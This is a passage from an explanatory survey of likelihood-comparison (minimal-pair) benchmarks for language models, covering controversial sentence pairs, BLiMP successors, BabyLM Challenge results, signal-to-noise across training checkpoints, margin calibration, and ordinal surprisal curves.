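GPT-2 was the only model that did not score significantly below the noise ceiling on the controversial new sentences. The noise ceiling is how well the other participants' majority vote predicted each person's choices. In one of its worst mistakes, GPT-2 gave a higher likelihood to "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" than to "You can reach his stories on an instant", while all ten people who judged the pair chose the second sentence.

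The method can also compare two ways of scoring text with the same model. For masked models, Golan and colleagues hid every word, revealed the words in random order, and averaged the results over 100 such orders. This score matched people's choices slightly less well than pseudo-log-likelihood on random pairs, but much better on new pairs chosen because the two scores disagreed.

The search behind the bottom row of the table covers thousands of replacements for each word, so it finds a model's worst mistakes. Scores below 50% show that such mistakes exist, but not that they are common in ordinary text.

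The test also measures more than grammar. In one pair of naturally occurring sentences, GPT-2 gave a higher probability to "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" than to "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand", while all ten people chose the second. Vernon Roche is a video game character, and people who may not have known the game aren't necessarily better judges than GPT-2 of which sentence is more likely to appear online.

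Selecting pairs on which models disagree can also add noise. At least nine out of ten people agreed on 52.2% of the random pairs but only 36.6% of the controversial natural pairs, although the figure was 60.0% for the controversial pairs of new sentences. If two excellent models disagree mainly where people do, the selected pairs will no longer show which model is better.

A more basic limitation is that the search misses mistakes that both models make, such as the 20 pairs that both failed in the example above. Shared mistakes may be becoming more important. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared the sentences that different models and human readers selected. The agreement score was 0.056 between two models from 2024, 0.178 between two from 2026, and 0.040 between two readers. The task was not likelihood comparison, but if the same trend holds there, models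 will disagree less often and share more of their mistakes.

### Which kinds of difficulty last?

| Test | Newest models tested | Evidence from people | Main source of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreqBLiMP | Gemma 4 | Accuracy falls on the contrasts that models find hard | Vocabulary, with some noise |
| LongTail-Swap | Small BabyLM models | None; Llama checked the items | Learning a word from very few examples |
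| CxMP | GPT-5, by prompting | At least 97% on eight of nine constructions | Meaning |
| HellaSwag-Pro | Models from 2024 | No drop from the original questions | Reasoning, mixed with unsuitable scoring |
| Controversial pairs | ELECTRA, from 2020 | Agreement depends on the kind of pair | Differences between the chosen models |

CxMP offers the strongest evidence that its new difficulty comes from the skill it is meant to test, but GPT-5's results suggest that it won't stay hard for the strongest models. Even recent models score low on FreqBLiMP, but most of that difficulty was already present in BLiMP.

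Many other successors test the same kinds of grammar in other languages. Popa and colleagues list benchmarks for Chinese, Japanese, Russian, Dutch, Turkish, Irish and Italian, and MultiBLiMP covers 101 languages. These benchmarks are new to the models mainly because the models have trained on less text in those languages, so more training text could make them easy. But some topics are hard in several languages. *BLiMPPI* notes that polarity items were among the hardest contrasts in the English, Chinese and Russian benchmarks.

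A test can also saturate sooner if its developers use language models to check the items. LongTail-Swap was filtered with Llama, and CxMP used a language model to judge whether the two sentences in each item matched. Such filters tend to make a benchmark easier. Tang and Qu found this effect when they showed chatbots the intended answer and asked whether native speakers would agree. Removing the pairs that the chatbots rejected raised scores by 2.7 to 4.5 points more than removing pairs at random.

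Controversial pairs are the easiest to renew, because researchers can repeat the search whenever new models appear. Each round needs fresh human judgments and access to the models' probabilities. The scores also depend on which models are included, so they can't show how much models have improved from year to year.

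## When is likelihood comparison still the right tool?

Likelihood comparison is still a good way to compare models trained on little text and to track a model's progress during training. It is much less useful for ranking the strongest models, because their scores can be too close together and most of their developers don't provide the probabilities that the test needs.

### Models trained on little text

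Entrants in the BabyLM Challenge train a model on at most 100 million words in the strict track, or 10 million in the strict-small track. According to the challenge's website, the model can have any design that can assign log-likelihoods or pseudo-log-likelihoods to text. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the official tests for 2026. Besides BLiMP and a supplement to it, they include EWoK, which tests everyday knowledge, and COMPS, which tests knowledge of the properties of things. In another test, Entity Tracking, the model must choose the correct contents of a box after objects have moved in and out.

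*Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) describes several entries with extra components that represent relations between words. The table shows the strict-track results for these entries and the organisers' GPT-2 baseline. In September 2026 this track had 55 entries.

| Model | Parameters | BLiMP (%) | Supplement (%) | EWoK (%) | COMPS (%) | Entity Tracking (%) |
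|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 baseline | 98 million | 74.7 | 65.0 | 54.4 | 55.9 | 16.9 |
| 12 layers | 123 million | 79.8 | 60.0 | 56.7 | 57.8 | 20.8 |
| 18 layers | 191 million | 80.6 | 62.0 | 57.0 | 58.4 | 20.9 |
| 18 layers, two-stage training | 191 million | 78.9 | 70.5 | 57.3 | 58.7 | 20.5 |
| 16 wider layers, two-stage training | 304 million | 79.5 | 71.0 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 20.9 |

BLiMP separates all four entries from the baseline by 4 to 6 points, though the entries are also larger than the baseline and used a different training recipe. BLiMP can't reliably rank the four against each other. Three training runs of the 12-layer model with different random seeds scored 79.8%, 79.2% and 78.8%. That 1-point range is more than half of the 1.7-point gap between the best and worst entries.

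The best strict entries have also reached the level at which much larger left-to-right models stop improving. According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the best English BLiMP score posted by 6 May 2026 was 80.75%. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' report on the previous year's challenge, noted that some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

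Scores in the strict-small track have more room to rise. The GPT-2 baseline scores 65.2% there, and Brasoveanu and colleagues' best entry came eighth of 127 on BLiMP with 72.3%. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports 71.2% for a model that has only 12 million parameters and reuses the same layers several times.

BLiMP is also useful for measuring the effect of more training text. The GPT-2 baseline scores 9.5 points higher in the strict track, which allows more training text, than in the strict-small track. Popa and colleagues found almost the same effect in Romanian, where training on ten times as many words of video captions raised accuracy by about 9 points.

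BLiMP and its companion tests can lead to different conclusions. Brasoveanu and colleagues' two-stage training, in which the model first reads separate lines and then whole documents, lowered the 18-layer model's BLiMP score by 1.7 points but raised its supplement score by 8.5. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026), models trained on the BabyLM texts scored better on BLiMP, while models trained on the Encyclopaedia Britannica often scored better on Entity Tracking.

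Entity Tracking results need particular caution. Charpentier and colleagues describe a version with five options, so guessing would score 20%. But *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) found that untrained masked models scored about 42%, because pseudo-log-likelihood favoured certain options for their length and word frequency. The models also did best on items with five moves and worst on items with none, the opposite of the real order of difficulty. Scores for left-to-right models can vary a lot between training runs. One of Brasoveanu and colleagues' three runs scored 33.6%, while the other two scored 20.8%.

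Testing an untrained model first is an easy way to catch such problems. Another useful check is to test a program that gives every sentence the same score. Papusoi and Nisioi (2025) noticed that a simple method based on word frequency did surprisingly well on BLiMP, and traced this to a flaw in the challenge's software that let a system get full marks by assigning the same likelihood to both sentences of every pair.

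### Following a model through training

Developers often test a model many times before training ends. BabyLM's 2025 rules asked for 28 checkpoints in the strict track: one every million words up to 10 million, then every 10 million up to 100 million, and every 100 million up to a billion. These totals count repeated readings of the same text. Likelihood comparison needs little enough computation to be run this often, because the model processes each text once and doesn't write anything. The organisers reduced the computation further by using only 20% of the items for the intermediate checkpoints.

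The test also works long before a model can follow instructions. Charpentier and colleagues considered replacing some of the challenge's other tasks with prompts, but found that models trained on so little text could not reliably learn a task from a prompt. They cite research suggesting that the mechanism needed for this develops only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

To be useful during training, a test must also give steady scores. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) defines signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores and noise as how much one model's score varies over its last few checkpoints, with both divided by the average score. A high signal-to-noise ratio means that real differences between models are large compared with random changes.

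Heineman and colleagues calculated this ratio for 30 benchmarks. They also measured how often small models' scores correctly predicted which of two training datasets would be better for a larger model. The table shows both results for the usual score, such as accuracy, and for bits per byte, which is the negative base-2 log-probability of the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes.

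| Benchmark | What the model does | Signal ÷ noise, usual score | Signal ÷ noise, bits per byte | Correct predictions, usual score (%) | Correct predictions, bits per byte (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Chooses an ending | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3 | 95.3 |
| ARC Challenge | Chooses an answer | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3 | 95.0 |
| PIQA | Chooses a solution | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3 | 72.7 |
| TriviaQA | Writes a short answer | 27.9 | 61.8 | 68.3 | 85.3 |
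| GSM8K | Solves a maths problem in writing | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0 | 76.7 |
| MBPP | Writes a program | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3 | 95.3 |

Accuracy on HellaSwag is fairly steady, despite the flaws in its wrong endings. The written maths and programming tests are very noisy for these models, which had at most a billion parameters and could solve few of the problems. But a model that can't yet write a correct program may still gradually assign a higher probability to one, and bits per byte measures that improvement.

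Bits per byte is computed only on the correct answers, so it doesn't compare them with wrong ones. It can improve just because the model has become better at predicting the style of the correct answers. It is therefore a good addition to accuracy during training, but not a replacement for a controlled pair.

Heineman and colleagues did not include BLiMP. The scores from Brasoveanu and colleagues' repeated training runs suggest that differences of about a point should be treated as noise. One solution is to average scores across several checkpoints. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested their models every 1,000 steps and averaged the results over the second half of training. They called a gain stable only if its average exceeded its standard deviation across those checkpoints.

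Their study also shows why BLiMP shouldn't be the only test during training. They trained models briefly on artificial sequences, such as interleaved brackets, and then on ordinary text. This usually improved results on ten general benchmarks, but BLiMP scores did not consistently rise with them, so a developer watching only BLiMP could have missed the benefit.

Results for separate paradigms can reveal problems that the average hides. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) tracked a model's results on each BLiMP paradigm over a training run of about 30,800 steps. The model's preferences were mostly in place by around step 6,000. In some paradigms, it preferred the wrong sentences both early and late in training. In others, it switched from the wrong preference to the right one, but it never switched the other way.

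### Obstacles with the strongest models

Accuracy can't rank the best models on the English part of *BLiMPPI*, where they are practically tied, and it gives a poor ranking of large models on BLiMP.

Testers can't compute the score for many commercial models. Likelihood comparison needs the probability of a text that the tester supplies, but some services return probabilities only for tokens the model has just written, and the model may never write the altered sentence. Laban, Wu and colleagues (2022) had to leave GPT-3 out of a likelihood test in *Near-Negative Distinction* for this kind of reason, although some of the test's answers came from GPT-3. Oba and Sugawara (2026) had the same problem with GPT-5 and used prompts instead.

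Some services also list the most likely next tokens, which can be enough to compare a simple pair. The tester supplies "The cats" and looks for "annoy" and "annoys" in the list. If only "annoy" appears, it must be the more probable of the two. If neither appears, the test gives no result. This method also can't show how the changed word affects the probability of the rest of the sentence.

Instruction tuning adds another difficulty, because the probabilities then also reflect which replies the developers want. A sentence scored outside any conversation can get a misleading score, as happened with the chat version of Gemma 4 31B. Testers can use the base model instead if the developer has released it, but the result may not apply to the version people use.

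### What the same data show when accuracy is tied

The margins contain much more information than the number of passes. One way to read them is to ask how the model divides its probability between the two sentences in a pair, as *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) does:

share of the good sentence = P(good) ÷ (P(good) + P(bad)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−margin))

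A margin of 0 gives a share of 50%, and a margin of 3 gives 95%. In the following invented example, models A and B each pass four of five pairs.

| Contrast | Margin, A | Share, A | Margin, B | Share, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 6.0 | 99.8% | 3.0 | 95.3% |
| Agreement across another noun | 4.0 | 98.2% | 2.0 | 88.1% |
| "Himself" or "herself" | 3.0 | 95.3% | 1.5 | 81.8% |
| "Ever" | 0.2 | 55.0% | 2.4 | 91.7% |
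| Island | −1.0 | 26.9% | −0.5 | 37.8% |

Model A has a larger average margin than model B, 2.44 against 1.68, but this may not mean that A has a stronger preference for good sentences. On every contrast except "ever", B's margin is exactly half of A's, which could happen if the two models had learned the same things and B spread its probability more evenly.

Temperature can have this effect. Doubling it exactly halves the difference in log-probability between two possible next tokens, and so roughly halves the margins between sentences, without changing what the model has learned. The size of a margin therefore depends partly on calibration, which is how well a model's probabilities match how often tokens actually occur. If a model is well calibrated, tokens that it gives a 30% probability turn up about 30% of the time.

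B's margin on the "ever" pair is 12 times as large as A's, which can't be explained by a difference in temperature that halves all the other margins. If many pairs showed this pattern, the tester could conclude that B has learned more about "ever". A's margin of 0.2 is also so small that changing a word elsewhere in the sentence might reverse its sign.

Correlating the margins with people's graded judgments avoids part of the calibration problem, because dividing all of a model's margins by the same number leaves the correlation unchanged. Hu and colleagues found such a correlation in both English and Chinese. But the tester needs a separate rating for each sentence in a pair.

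Results by paradigm can also separate models with similar totals. On Popa and colleagues' larger set of Romanian pairs, RoGPT2 scored 94% and RoBERT 95%. But RoBERT scored 6.2 points higher on argument structure (the objects and other phrases a verb can take), while RoGPT2 scored 2.3 points higher on clitics (short pronouns that attach to a verb). The first difference is about 24 of 383 pairs, so it is unlikely to be chance. The second is about 17 of 727 and is less certain.

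### Curves instead of pairs

A pair forces a choice between two texts, which suits grammar better than questions of degree. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, proposes using a rating scale instead:

1. The tester writes a prompt that explains a scale, such as 1 to 5, and ends just before the answer.
2. The tester reads off the surprisal of each number. The number with the lowest surprisal is the model's rating.
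3. The surprisals together form a curve. The tester converts them into probabilities that add up to 1 and calculates their entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread.

Entropy = −Σ p × log p

Suppose two models both rate a sentence 4 out of 5. The first gives the numbers 1 to 5 probabilities of 2%, 3%, 10%, 75% and 10%. The second gives them 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 25%. The entropies, using natural logarithms, are 0.86 and 1.54. An even spread over the five numbers would give the maximum of 1.61, so the second model's probabilities are close to even.

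Katz tried this on tasks such as recognising figurative language and deciding whether a statement describes a cause. The curves were generally lowest near the expected ratings, and entropy tended to be higher for ambiguous items. The method needs the probabilities of only a few numbers, so a service that lists the most likely next tokens may be enough.

The method also brings back the problems of prompting. A model must be able to use the scale, which rules out most BabyLM entries, and relabeling the ends of the scale can change the curve. Entropy depends on calibration, just as margins do. Katz regards it as an open question how far the difference between two surprisals measures a model's confidence.

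### Recognising good text and writing it

A model can give good texts a higher probability than bad ones and still write badly. In the example from the first section, the model gave "annoy" a probability of 0.0002 and "annoys" a probability of 0.00001 after "The cats". Together, the two words account for about 0.02% of the probability, and the pair doesn't test how the model distributes the rest among other words. It also doesn't test whether the model can keep a long answer accurate and consistent.

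Laban and colleagues reduced this gap by building pairs from mistakes models had actually made. They took texts people had already judged and paired a good one with a flawed one written for the same input. In one dataset, ten teachers had marked machine-written quiz questions as acceptable, badly worded, aimed at the wrong answer or unsuited to the passage. Their labels produced 2,686 pairs. A model passed a pair if it gave the acceptable question the higher mean log-probability per token.

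For quiz questions, the pass rates matched the teachers' ranking of the models better than standard automatic measures did, with a rank correlation of 0.78 against at most 0.65. Many of those measures count the words a model's text shares with a human-written one, so they can penalise a good answer that is worded differently. For summaries, two of the newer automatic measures did slightly better than the pairs, at 0.75 against 0.70. These comparisons included only seven models for quiz questions and five for summaries, so the exact correlations are uncertain.

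The pairs also showed a difference between two summarising models, BART and PEGASUS, that were almost tied on a word-overlap measure. PEGASUS was better at avoiding factual errors overall, but BART did better on one type, errors about who did what.

Even so, a model that recognises other models' mistakes can still make its own. ProphetNet passed more of the quiz pairs than the larger version of BART did (67.7% against 64.2%), but teachers had accepted fewer of its questions (53.5% against 58.4%). A model may also make kinds of mistakes that are not in any of the pairs.

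Testing the model's own writing would reveal those mistakes, but someone has to judge each text. Human judges are expensive and don't always agree, and a language model used as a judge may share the tested model's biases. Automatic scoring is most reliable when the answer is short and clearly right or wrong. That may be why TriviaQA, which asks for short factual answers, had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than HellaSwag in Heineman and colleagues' study, even though models had to write the TriviaQA answers.
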